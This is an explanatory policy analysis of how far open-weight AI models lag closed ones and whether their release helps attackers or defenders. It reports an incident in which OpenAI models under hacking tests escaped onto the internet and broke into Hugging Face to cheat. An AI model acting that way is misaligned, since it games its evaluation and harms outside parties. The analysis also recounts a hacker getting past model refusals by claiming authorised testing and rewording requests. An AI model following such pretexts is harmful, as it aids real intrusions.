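GLM-5.2's lag behind closed models has at least three estimates, which differ by test. AISI measured four months on short hacking tasks and almost seven on the simulated network. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that it matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier on an index of general ability. Closed models also lead by more in some kinds of work than in others. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's finding that open models were close to parity in coding and general knowledge but behind in reasoning, finding information in long documents and complex tasks with many steps. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Premise 5 depends on the lag in the dangerous ability itself, and nobody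 has published a comparable series of measurements for biology.

The measured gap also depends on the age of the test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that using one set for all models is a mistake. Once most models get nearly everything right on a test, their scores are close even if their abilities differ widely. Mozilla's measure of the average gap between open and closed models' benchmark scores fell from 8.04 percentage points in January 2024 to almost zero in February 2025, then rose to 3.3. Yet in AISI's internal hacking tests, open-weight models from much of 2025 were six to ten months behind closed ones.

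Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or by training on similar problems, so that its scores rise faster than its usefulness. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi suspects this of Kimi K3 and adds that Moonshot reported all its scores at the model's maximum effort. He guessed the lag at about six months, twice Raschka's figure. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index in the autumn so that developers can't train on most of it, according to PYMNTS. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 3 points behind the leader on that index. By December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The wider gap is consistent with tuning to the old tests but doesn't prove it, because new closed models had also come out in the meantime.

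Weak elicitation has the opposite effect. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, and it thinks its results slightly understate what they can do. It also didn't fine-tune them for hacking, which only someone with the weights can do freely. The token limit matters too, since AISI has found that raising it changes both models' measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move.

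Most estimates start the clock when a company releases a closed model, because outsiders rarely know when it finished the model. But

lag from completion = lag from release + time the company kept the finished model to itself

Raschka therefore warns that companies may have reached the scores earlier with private models. The measured lag also depends on which release date is used for the open model. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service eleven days before publishing its weights, so it was 53 days behind by the first date and 64 by the second. For comparing companies' technical skill, the relevant lag is the time between the completion of the two models. For assessing marginal risk, the lag should be measured to the publication of the weights, because only then does the developer lose control of the model.

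A release-day lag can also hide how long people waited for a particular ability. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind closed models, because a closed model first reached its score in May 2024. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that the Llama model took more than a year to match GPT-4, released in March 2023, on a test of programming for machine learning. If the danger had begun at GPT-4's level, the longer lag would have been the relevant one. Nobody yet knows the lag for levels that no open-weight model has reached, so AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

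These estimates mostly describe models running on a hosting company's machines. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below. Someone who wants to avoid a host's oversight and can't afford a large cluster is therefore more than four months behind the best closed models.

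### What sets the lag

Computing power explains less of the lag than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. GPT-4, from 2023, took five times as many and scores 20 points lower. GPT-5 may have taken 16 times as many as DeepSeek-V3.2, though Epoch AI calls that figure speculative. It scores only 3.5 points higher, which is less than three months of progress at 15 points a year. Better methods have evidently made up for much of the difference in computing power.

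More computing power still helps a developer that already has good methods. Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model so far, and thezvi attributes many of its gains to its size. Anthropic argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and therefore supports restricting their sale. Hindustan Times describes the chip shortage as one reason Chinese developers train models to run efficiently, for instance with mixture-of-experts designs like Kimi K3's. That efficiency may work against the aim of the restrictions.

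Methods spread quickly once people know they work. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later. OpenAI had not published its training method but had shown that the approach was worth pursuing. DeepSeek then published both its weights and a description of its training, which made the approach easier for others to copy. Matching GPT-4 had taken much longer, perhaps because it required a very large training run rather than a new idea.

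Distillation is training one model on another model's outputs. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then fine-tunes its own model to make

loss(w) = − Σ log p(teacher's next token | question and teacher's earlier tokens; w)

as small as possible. This is ordinary fine-tuning with text from the teacher. It takes much less computing than discovering the same skills by trial and error, because the teacher has already found good answers and often written out the steps. But it can't begin until the developer can use the teacher, so it shortens the lag without removing it.

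In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that Chinese developers were distilling its models on an industrial scale. In July it said that distillation could not make Chinese models equal to American ones but could bring them "within a few months" of the frontier. The White House stepped up similar accusations that month, less than a week after Kimi K3 launched, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect those developers' training data. Even firm proof that a company had distilled Claude would not establish how much distillation had improved its model.

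Thezvi thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Kimi K3's performance but explains far from all of it. He notes that a preliminary, unofficial estimate puts the model exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models in Epoch AI's index, so there is no sudden leap to explain. But if earlier Chinese models were also distilled, the trend already includes the benefit, which weakens his argument.

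The Decoder suggests that distillation might also explain why Kimi K3 did relatively badly at hacking. Closed models' filters block many hacking requests, which would leave little for a model trained on their outputs to copy. The later Kimi K3.1 Pro scored much higher. Moonshot attributes the improvement to security material in its training data and to practice on security tasks during reinforcement learning, which doesn't require another model's outputs.

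### Whether the lag will last

If leading companies hold back finished models for longer, the lag measured from release will shrink even if open-weight developers work no faster. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in February, and an open-weight model matches it in June. The lag is four months from release and five from completion. If the company waits until May to release the model, the lag from release falls to one month. The delay might also slow open-weight developers who rely on distillation. If they then needed until August to match the model, the lag would be three months from release but seven from completion. Some American companies were already slowing their releases in August 2026 because of security risks, so a short lag measured since then is weaker evidence that open-weight developers are catching up. A halt in training, unlike a delay in release,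 would stop the frontier from advancing, and the lag could close altogether.

The lag also depends on a few companies continuing to publish their models' weights. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. Had Moonshot kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed, the lag would have been longer, but at most 177 days, because Amazon's Ergo was already public. Moonshot's decision therefore shortened the lag by at most 84 days. If several companies stopped publishing at once, the lag would grow by a day every day until one of them or another company published again.

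There are signs that developers are retreating from open release. An analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reported by @IT, found longer delays between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons rather than safety reviews. Moonshot tightened its licence terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, and Alibaba restricted commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8 model before keeping Qwen4-Max closed. Training these models is expensive, and a company that gives away the weights has no obvious way to earn the money back. But Chinese developers have state support, and cloud companies can profit from customers who come for the models. Companies also change their minds. Meta made Muse Spark a closed model in April 2026 and now has an open-weight version, and OpenAI returned to open weights with gpt-oss after years of closed releases.

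A developer may also withhold one ability, such as hacking, and publish the rest, so that open models' lag in hacking grows while their general lag shrinks. Moonshot says that open models should not extend what attackers can do. Consistent with that aim, its published Kimi K3.1 Pro scored below the 85.7% that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash achieved on the same test. The unfiltered version scored 90.5%, higher than DeepSeek's model. Moonshot's restraint can keep the lag in hacking from shrinking only until another developer publishes an equally skilled model.

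## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

When an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, security teams, researchers and ordinary businesses can benefit from downloading it, as attackers can. Premise 6 is that these benefits do not make up for the added harm. In computer security, whether this is true depends largely on how quickly people repair the flaws that models find, and so far models have found far more flaws than people have repaired. Defences against a new disease usually take much longer to develop than a software patch.

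### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The technology industry responded with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. More than 70 companies signed it at first. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, which signed later.

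The signatories argue that openness improves safety because many researchers can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, whereas a closed model may fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They say that defenders need models about as capable as attackers' models, and can run open-weight models on their own machines. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and gives a few companies control over critical technology.

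Supporters of open release compare open weights with open-source software, which many programmers inspect and improve. The comparison is only partly apt, because maintainers can correct a fault in open-source software and users get the correction with the next update, whereas an attacker can keep using an old model with a weak safeguard.

In Anthropic's reply on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic argues that banning American businesses from using these models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are seldom the ones likely to misuse them. Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition for at least some uses, but he doesn't accept that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

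Amodei asks for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release, rather than a ban. To be effective, the tests would have to cover Chinese developers too. Amodei thinks China might agree to this because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. He wants the tests to settle whether a model helps attackers more than defenders. They can answer only part of that question, because they can show what a model can do but not how quickly defenders will act, such as how long a hospital will take to install a security update.

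Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the processors people need to run downloaded models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and many of the smaller signatories host open-weight models or build products on them. Anthropic sells closed models, and the chip controls it also supports would hold back its Chinese competitors. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had already accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but says this was never his goal. OpenAI also sells closed models but signed the letter, so a company's business model doesn't fully predict its position.

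### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Earlier that month, an automated attacker had broken into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing system. The attacker then collected passwords and keys and moved through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend.

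Hugging Face's staff wanted to use a language model to reconstruct an attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The closed models they tried first, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, blocked the requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands. The staff switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own machines. They say they did in hours what would usually take days, and that none of the stolen credentials or the attacker's data left the company.

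The attacker was a group of OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability. OpenAI reports that the models got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, and broke in to cheat. By the time the two companies' security teams made contact, Hugging Face had begun containing the attack and reconstructing it with open models. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives vetted users more help with security work, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*.

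The case shows that a closed model's safeguards can hinder a defender during an emergency and that an open-weight model can do the work instead. It doesn't show how often this happens. It also doesn't show how much open-weight models help attackers, because the models that broke in were closed and under their developer's control. Hugging Face also depends on open models for its business, although its staff wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

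Observers drew different lessons from the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue wanted powerful, unrestricted models for "all defenders (not just a few selected ones)". Shrenik Kothari, an analyst quoted by CNA, thought closed developers should keep their safeguards but control access more finely. If Hugging Face had joined the trusted access programme before the attack, a closed model might have done the analysis. But the company would have had to send sensitive data to a supplier while still working out what the intruder had taken.

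Another case from 2026 suggests that refusals can depend more on how people word a request than on what they intend. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker with little apparent skill who broke into at least 14 companies using the closed models Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models that he was carrying out an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he was able to continue by rewording his requests. The two cases are not directly comparable, because Hugging Face tried newer models, which may have had stricter safeguards.

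### When equally good tools favour one side

A model that finds flaws in software is useful both to people who want to repair them and to people who want to exploit them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) summarises a finding by Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) that extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers when the overall level is low and defenders when it is high. An attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, but software that doesn't change has a limited number of flaws, so a thorough defender can eventually find nearly all of them.

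A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. If defenders repair everything they find,

flaws that only attackers have found = 100 × p × (1 − p)

This comes to 9 when p is 0.1, rises to 25 when p is 0.5, and falls back to 9 when p is 0.9. Improving everyone's models therefore hurts defenders at first and then helps them. If both sides use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders further.

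The improvement depends on defenders repairing the flaws they find. If they repair only one in eight, the number open to attackers becomes 100 × p × (1 − p/8), which is about 10 when p is 0.1 and about 80 when p is 0.9. At that repair rate, the number keeps rising as the models improve, so finding more flaws mostly helps attackers.

Speeding up both sides equally can also increase the number of attacks. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws as a queue. A flaw joins the queue when someone discovers it and leaves when someone patches or exploits it. Suppose people discover 100 flaws a month and attackers exploit 10 of them before a patch arrives. If discovery, patching and attack all become twice as fast, attackers still exploit one flaw in ten, which is now 20 a month. The increase can't last if the supply of flaws runs out, as it would in Garfinkel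 and Dafoe's fixed program. But programmers keep writing new code, and AI is helping them write more of it.

Real data so far is less alarming. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set AI agents to attack and defend live systems in contests. The attackers had no statistically significant advantage in breaking in when a defence counted as successful only if it also kept the service running. The contests lasted 15 minutes and put both sides under the same constraints, so they don't represent a company with old software and no security staff.

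Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that reports of new flaws had risen sharply by mid-2026, but that the number attackers exploited was not growing from year to year. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws found by AI. Both findings cover only detected exploitation in the first half of the year, before the release of Kimi K3. They are good evidence that a wave of AI-driven attacks had not yet arrived, but little evidence of what stronger open-weight models will do.

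### Who gets the model first

A developer can give defenders a head start by letting them use a model before others. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partner organisations, most of them makers of widely used software, found more than ten thousand serious flaws in roughly the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with the older Opus 4.6.

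A head start works only if defenders finish before attackers get something equally good. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives the chance of this as

P(defenders finish first) = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here τ is the head start in years, 1/μ is the average time defenders need to put protection in place, and 1/λ is the average time attackers need to obtain a substitute. The formula assumes that both times vary randomly and that each side's daily chance of success stays constant. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average, attackers need three months, and the head start is a year. The head start then has an 11% chance of succeeding, and making it unlimited would barely raise that chance. With his main set of values, in which defenders need about five months and attackers about a year, a four-month head start succeeds about half the time.

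Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get its abilities. Under the same main values, a well-resourced attacker has a 61% chance of obtaining a substitute within a year, so publishing the weights adds 39 percentage points to the attacker's chance of access by then. It adds 50 points for ordinary defenders because they are slower to find substitutes. This favours release, but publication adds nearly 100 points for petty criminals, who have almost no other route in this analysis. The values are illustrative, and Commey found that each release policy he compared, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, was best under some assumptions.

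### How fast repair is and whom it reaches

Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software shows how far repair can fall behind discovery. By 2 November 2026, its models had produced 37,966 possible findings. The company had reported 5,087 of them to the software's maintainers and knew of 629 that had been patched, about one in eight of those reported (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the reports were very recent, and others may have been false alarms because nobody had checked them independently. Still, patching has sped up. VulnCheck had counted only 202 fixes about five months into the project.

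People have become the bottleneck, because someone has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and test it. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported by then. The average may cover only the flaws that maintainers patched quickly. Companies working on their own code were much faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale.

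A published patch protects only the people who install it, and attackers can learn from it where the flaw was, as the Firefox attacks built with GLM 5.3 showed. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40% used two-factor authentication.

Murphy and Stone call such businesses "trailing-edge organizations". Many have got away with poor security because skilled attackers are scarce and choose more profitable targets. If models make each attack much cheaper, these businesses become worth attacking too. A model that helps Google find every flaw in its own software does little for a small firm that runs old programs and has nobody to update them.

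### An illustration with two months of exposure

Suppose a closed model that is very good at finding flaws comes out in January. Defenders start using it at once and need six months to find, patch and install. An open-weight model of the same ability comes out four months later, in May. From then until July, attackers can use it to find flaws that defenders have not yet dealt with:

exposure = time to patch − head start = 6 − 4 = 2 months

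When the head start is longer than the time to patch, there is no exposure. The result changes a good deal with the circumstances.

| Circumstances | Head start | Time to patch | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders start when the closed model comes out | 4 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| Defenders get access three months before that | 7 months | 6 months | None |
| The closed model refuses their requests, so they wait for the open one | None | 6 months | 6 months |
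| An organisation needs a year to patch | 4 months | 12 months | 8 months |

Averages can hide some of the danger. If half of all organisations need three months and half need nine, the average is still six. The fast half are never exposed and the slow half are exposed for five months, so the average exposure is two and a half months rather than two. Attackers can also look for the slower organisations.

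The four-month lag in the illustration is at the short end of AISI's estimate for hacking, which runs to seven months. With a seven-month lag, defenders in the first row would finish patching in time. But attackers who get past the closed model's safeguards don't have to wait for the open one, so exposure could begin in January. The developer of the open-weight model could also give defenders enough time by publishing two months later. That works only if defenders spend the extra time patching, and they will have to patch again when a stronger model finds flaws that the last one missed.

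### Biology

Anthropic worries that biology will favour attackers much more strongly. Amodei writes that sufficiently capable models might let people use widely available materials to turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. If a vaccine took two years from the day a closed model came out, the four-month lag in the illustration would leave people exposed for 20 months instead of two.

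The calculation may even be too generous to defenders. A programmer can use a model to find a software flaw, repair it before anyone attacks, and send out the fix as an update. But a vaccine developer usually has to know which pathogen to prepare for, and even if a model speeds up the design, the vaccine must still be tested in trials, manufactured and distributed.

Screening DNA orders could stop some attacks earlier. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. But a customer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so the protection depends on nearly all suppliers taking part. Companies and governments would have to agree on this, and a better AI model does little to speed that up.

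Biological attackers face obstacles too. Murphy and Stone note that a cyberattack requires only a laptop, whereas making a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory. In the Active Site trial, novices with AI models were no more likely to complete the core laboratory work than novices without them. Defence is therefore slower in biology than in cybersecurity, but attacks are still harder too. Amodei presents the imbalance as a worry, not an established fact, but if models removed the laboratory obstacles, the defences could not catch up in a few months.

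### Preparing for models that nobody can withhold

Uren thinks trying to keep dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for a world where everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, mainly by improving security across government and business. This approach, often called societal resilience, aims to reduce the harm an attack can do, no matter who has the model.

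Some defensive work doesn't depend on finding particular flaws. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, multi-factor authentication and detailed logs, because these help even when a patch arrives late. In biology, better ventilation and stocks of protective masks would work against many pathogens.

But defenders need time to prepare, and withholding a model is one way to give it to them. Uren's case is strongest for routine hacking, for which open-weight models are already good enough. It is weaker for abilities that no open-weight model has yet, because a delay of even a few months could let the slowest organisations catch up. Withholding a model helps little, though, if nobody prepares in the meantime.

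### What open weights have contributed to safety research

The signatories of the July letter say that openness helps researchers develop safeguards, but they name no results. Research on tamper resistance has produced some. Qi and colleagues tested TAR and RepNoise, Che and colleagues recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge, and Rosati and colleagues challenged the Deep Ignorance results. All of this work required changing a model's weights, which nobody can do through a chat window.

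Much of this work is about the safeguards of open-weight models, so it would matter less if developers released fewer such models. Some of it also helps developers of closed models, who can use the same tampering tests on their own safeguards.

These studies mostly used small models, so researchers could do the same work with weights that are already public. But some questions need larger or more recent models. Dombrowski and colleagues, for example, needed large models to see that the safety gap grows with size. Small models may also be unable to recognise when they are being tested, in which case researchers can't use them to study how models behave when they recognise a test.

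For those questions, a developer could let approved researchers fine-tune a closed model and inspect its internal states on the developer's machines. This would keep the weights from spreading, but the developer would choose who got access and could turn away its critics. Publishing the weights lets anyone check the developer's claims without permission.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) hopes that American developers will devise safeguards that users can't easily remove and spread them worldwide through open releases. He suggests that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety. Safer models might become the usual choice for businesses and so reduce accidents. They would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because an attacker can pick whichever capable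 model has the weakest safeguards.

### Which benefits need the newest models

Hugging Face's investigators used GLM-5.2, whose hacking ability was about four months behind the frontier, against a group of models that included an unreleased one. They evidently didn't need the best model to read logs and sort real damage from false trails. Mozilla's results with Mythos Preview suggest that finding the most obscure flaws may require the best model, but Mythos Preview is a closed model that Mozilla used through vetted access.

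Privacy and local control require a downloadable model that is good enough for the task, and an older one often is. The July letter itself recommends keeping frontier models for frontier problems and using smaller, specialised models for everything else. By that reasoning, businesses could get much of the economic benefit of open weights from models that add little new danger.

Competition depends more on recent releases. A company that needs the best available model for a hard task can't threaten to switch to one that is two years old, so old weights do little to hold down the price of the newest closed models. Vetted access doesn't help either, because the customer still depends on the same supplier. Delaying publication by a few months would weaken the pressure on prices but not remove it, since many customers can wait that long for a cheaper model they can run themselves.

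## How governance reports deal with missing evidence

A developer deciding whether to publish a new model near the frontier can be almost certain of premise 1 and fairly confident that people can undo trained refusals, but it usually knows much less about the other premises. Five reports published between 2023 and 2026 advise developers and governments on what to do in the meantime. They agree on many of the facts but give different advice, mainly because they disagree about who should have to prove what.

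### Five reports

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues wrote the earliest of these reports, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, for the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2023. They accepted that openness had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI. They thought existing models were arguably not yet capable enough to cause the most extreme harms, but that some models of the "near future" might be. They also expected open release of such models to help attackers more than defenders, partly because attackers can study the weights for weaknesses that are slow and difficult to fix. They concluded that developers should keep some highly capable models closed, "at least initially".

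In October 2023, President Biden ordered a study of AI models with downloadable weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, received 332 public comments and published its findings in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from similar models with closed weights, the risk from other technology (including smaller AI models), and the risk from weights that are already public. NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict release for now.

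A year later, Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, gave stricter advice in *Beyond the Binary*. Most models could stay open. Developers would share those above a set level of risk only with vetted researchers, as some medical databases are shared, or let researchers use them in a controlled environment without giving them the weights. *Beyond the Binary* says that if a developer can't release a model safely, "it must not be released at all".

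The other two reports come from international groups of scientists. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) followed in July. Yoshua Bengio chaired the first report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the two are not fully independent. The panel describes its role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

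Tse and colleagues cite both scientific reports to support the point that developers cannot observe how people use released weights. According to their account, the first report says the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, and the second urgently calls for shared risk thresholds. The last two rows of the table rely partly on this account.

The numbers in the table refer to the six premises, which concern (1) loss of control, (2) removable safeguards, (3) dangerous capability, (4) real help with serious harm, (5) help beyond what people could get anyway, and (6) benefits too small to make up for the harm.

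| Report | Established | Open | Default advice | Who must prove what | What would change the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seger and colleagues, 2023 | 1 and 2 | 3 to 6, though some future models may meet them all | Assess highly capable models first and keep the riskiest closed initially | Developers must assess the risks, including those from fine-tuning | Better safeguards and a more resilient society |
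| NTIA, 2024 | 1, and 2 for most existing safeguards | 3 to 6 for future models | Allow release and monitor the risks | Supporters of a restriction must show significant evidence of risk | Warning signs that cross thresholds set in advance |
| *Beyond the Binary*, 2025 | 1 and 2 | 3 to 6, depending on the model | Give wider access to models with better evidence of safety | Developers must give credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks | Safeguards or tracing methods good enough to meet that standard |
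| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | 1, at least for supervision | 6 | No general verdict on release | Nobody in particular | New evidence |
| United Nations panel, 2026 | 1, at least for supervision | 4, for novices with advanced models | Agree on shared risk thresholds | Nobody in particular | New evidence, through regular updates |

The choice of emphasis matters more than the table shows. Özcan and colleagues cite the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report when they argue that future models will very probably help people with average expertise do harm. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of the open-weight developer Z.AI, quote the 2026 edition on the benefits of openness. Both points may be right, but they don't settle whether a developer should publish a particular model.

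Two 2025 reports on biological misuse, which Özcan and colleagues compare, differ in a similar way. The US National Academies and RAND agreed that AI could not yet create a biological threat by itself and that a person still needed considerable expertise. But the National Academies looked mainly at specialised tools for tasks such as designing proteins, and mentioned general-purpose models only as a possible future concern. RAND tested language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert-level performance in biology. A government might therefore keep watching if it relied on the first report but act if it relied on the second.

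A shorter guide, the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, is unusually clear about which of its claims are uncertain. It states as fact that nobody can roll back a release and that people can remove safeguards quickly and cheaply. But it describes its ratings of protective measures as the "best guess" of the institute's technical staff, and adds that future research could change their view of which measures matter most. It rates filtering the training data near the top. The institute had helped produce the evidence for filtering, and Rosati and colleagues have since disputed that evidence, so the caution about the ratings was justified.

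### The burden of proof

NTIA says restrictions on weights "should require significant evidence of risk", and that the government should consider them only when the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. Özcan and colleagues want the developer to show, before release, that it can deal with the risks. The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, but when it is unclear, NTIA's rule favours release and Özcan and colleagues' rule favours restriction.

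Because so few novices finished the core laboratory tasks in the Active Site trial, for example, people applying the two rules could reach different conclusions without misreading the result. Under NTIA's rule, they could say that the trial found no significant evidence of risk. Under the stricter rule, they could say that the developer still had something to prove, because the trial had not ruled out AI models more than doubling the number of novices who finish.

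Each rule can require evidence that nobody can provide. A model might slightly raise the chance of a very rare disaster, but no trial of realistic size could detect that before release, so the model would stay available under NTIA's rule. Conversely, no number of failed attacks proves that a safeguard will hold. If "credible evidence" meant proof, developers could never publish a model with dangerous knowledge, however good its safeguards were.

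The word "credible" therefore needs a definition. Özcan and colleagues describe the tamper-resistant training method TAR as promising, though they call such methods early-stage and ask for more testing. Qi and colleagues had found the year before that most of TAR's resistance disappeared when they repeated the attacks. A developer could still have cited the original TAR results in good faith as credible evidence of a strong safeguard. A rule that puts the burden on developers works only if someone independent checks what they submit.

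Seger and colleagues give governments a larger role. They doubt that all developers will adopt risk assessments voluntarily, and suggest that governments enforce them through liability law, licences or fines when the stakes are high enough. They warn that governments would first have to build the capacity to do this, and call for immediate work on the costs and legality of each option.

### The two possible errors

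A developer or government can make two mistakes about a release. It can restrict a harmless model, which deprives people of the benefits, or it can release a dangerous one. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, B the benefit lost by restricting a harmless model, and H the net harm of releasing a dangerous one. If the only choice is between releasing now and never releasing, then release is better on average when

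p < B ÷ (B + H)

If the benefit B and the harm H are equal, release is better when the chance of danger is below 50%. If the harm would be 19 times as large as the benefit, the chance has to be below 5%. A burden of proof roughly sets this limit. NTIA's rule implies a fairly high limit and the rule in *Beyond the Binary* implies a low one, although neither report gives a number.

In practice there is a third choice, which is to wait and learn more. Suppose that a model would bring benefits worth one unit a month for 24 months, until better models replace it. There is a 5% chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it would also cause 300 units of harm. A six-month study would establish for certain whether it is dangerous. The expected values are

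release now: 24 − 0.05 × 300 = 9

wait, then release only if safe: 0.95 × 18 = 17.1

never release: 0

Releasing the model now would do more good than harm on average, but waiting is almost twice as good. Economists call the difference of 8.1 units the option value of waiting. It exists because a developer who waits can still release the model later, but can't take it back once it's released.

Suppose instead that the developer could recall every copy after six months, and that the harm built up evenly over the 24 months. Releasing a dangerous model would then bring six units of benefit and 75 of harm before the recall. The expected value of releasing now would be

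0.95 × 24 + 0.05 × (6 − 75) = 19.35

For a company with a closed model, launching a service is generally better than waiting, because the company can withdraw it if something goes wrong. The same uncertainty about what might go wrong can therefore justify launching a closed model and holding back the weights of an equally capable open one.

Waiting is worthwhile only if something improves in the meantime. If the developer learned nothing in six months and then published anyway, the expected value would fall to 18 − 15, or 3. With these numbers, the study has to detect a dangerous model at least 43% of the time to justify the delay, even if it never raises a false alarm. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like Active Site's would meet that standard if "dangerous" meant tripling a novice's odds of success, but not if it meant doubling them.

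All these numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. Waiting would help less if a rival published an equally capable model during the study, because much of the harm would happen anyway. It would help more if defenders used the six months to repair their systems, even if nobody learned anything from the study.

### What delay costs

NTIA gives several reasons not to restrict weights without good evidence. It expects restrictions to make advanced models less transparent and to slow research, including on safety and bias. Restrictions could also drive investment and talent to countries with looser rules, while developers elsewhere kept publishing weights. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers publishing weights, as some courts have found it does for open-source software.

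A restriction might also fail to cover the models people use to cause harm. The order that commissioned the study defined the study's subject as models with at least tens of billions of parameters. NTIA points out that people make synthetic images of child sexual abuse with much smaller models, so the best-documented harm from open weights fell outside the definition the agency had to use.

NTIA's more basic objection to waiting is that a ban on publishing weights would make it harder to gather evidence about them. If so, waiting would lose much of its value. Restrictions would slow some of this research but not stop it, because developers can run worst-case tests before they publish, and much of the outside research can use models that are already public. NTIA itself recommends testing closed models to find out what open ones will soon be able to do.

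Restrictions can also last longer than the reasons for them. In the example, if the study shows that the model is safe but the restriction stays in force, waiting is worse than releasing at once would have been once the total delay passes about fourteen and a half months. A company can lift its own restriction in a day, but a legislature has to find time to repeal a law. People who never had the model may not know what they are missing, so they have little reason to press for repeal.

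Numerical limits become outdated especially quickly. NTIA noted in July 2024 that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 8B already beat the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks. The smaller model did not exist when Biden signed the order. A restriction based only on the order's size limit would have covered the older model but not the one that outperformed it.

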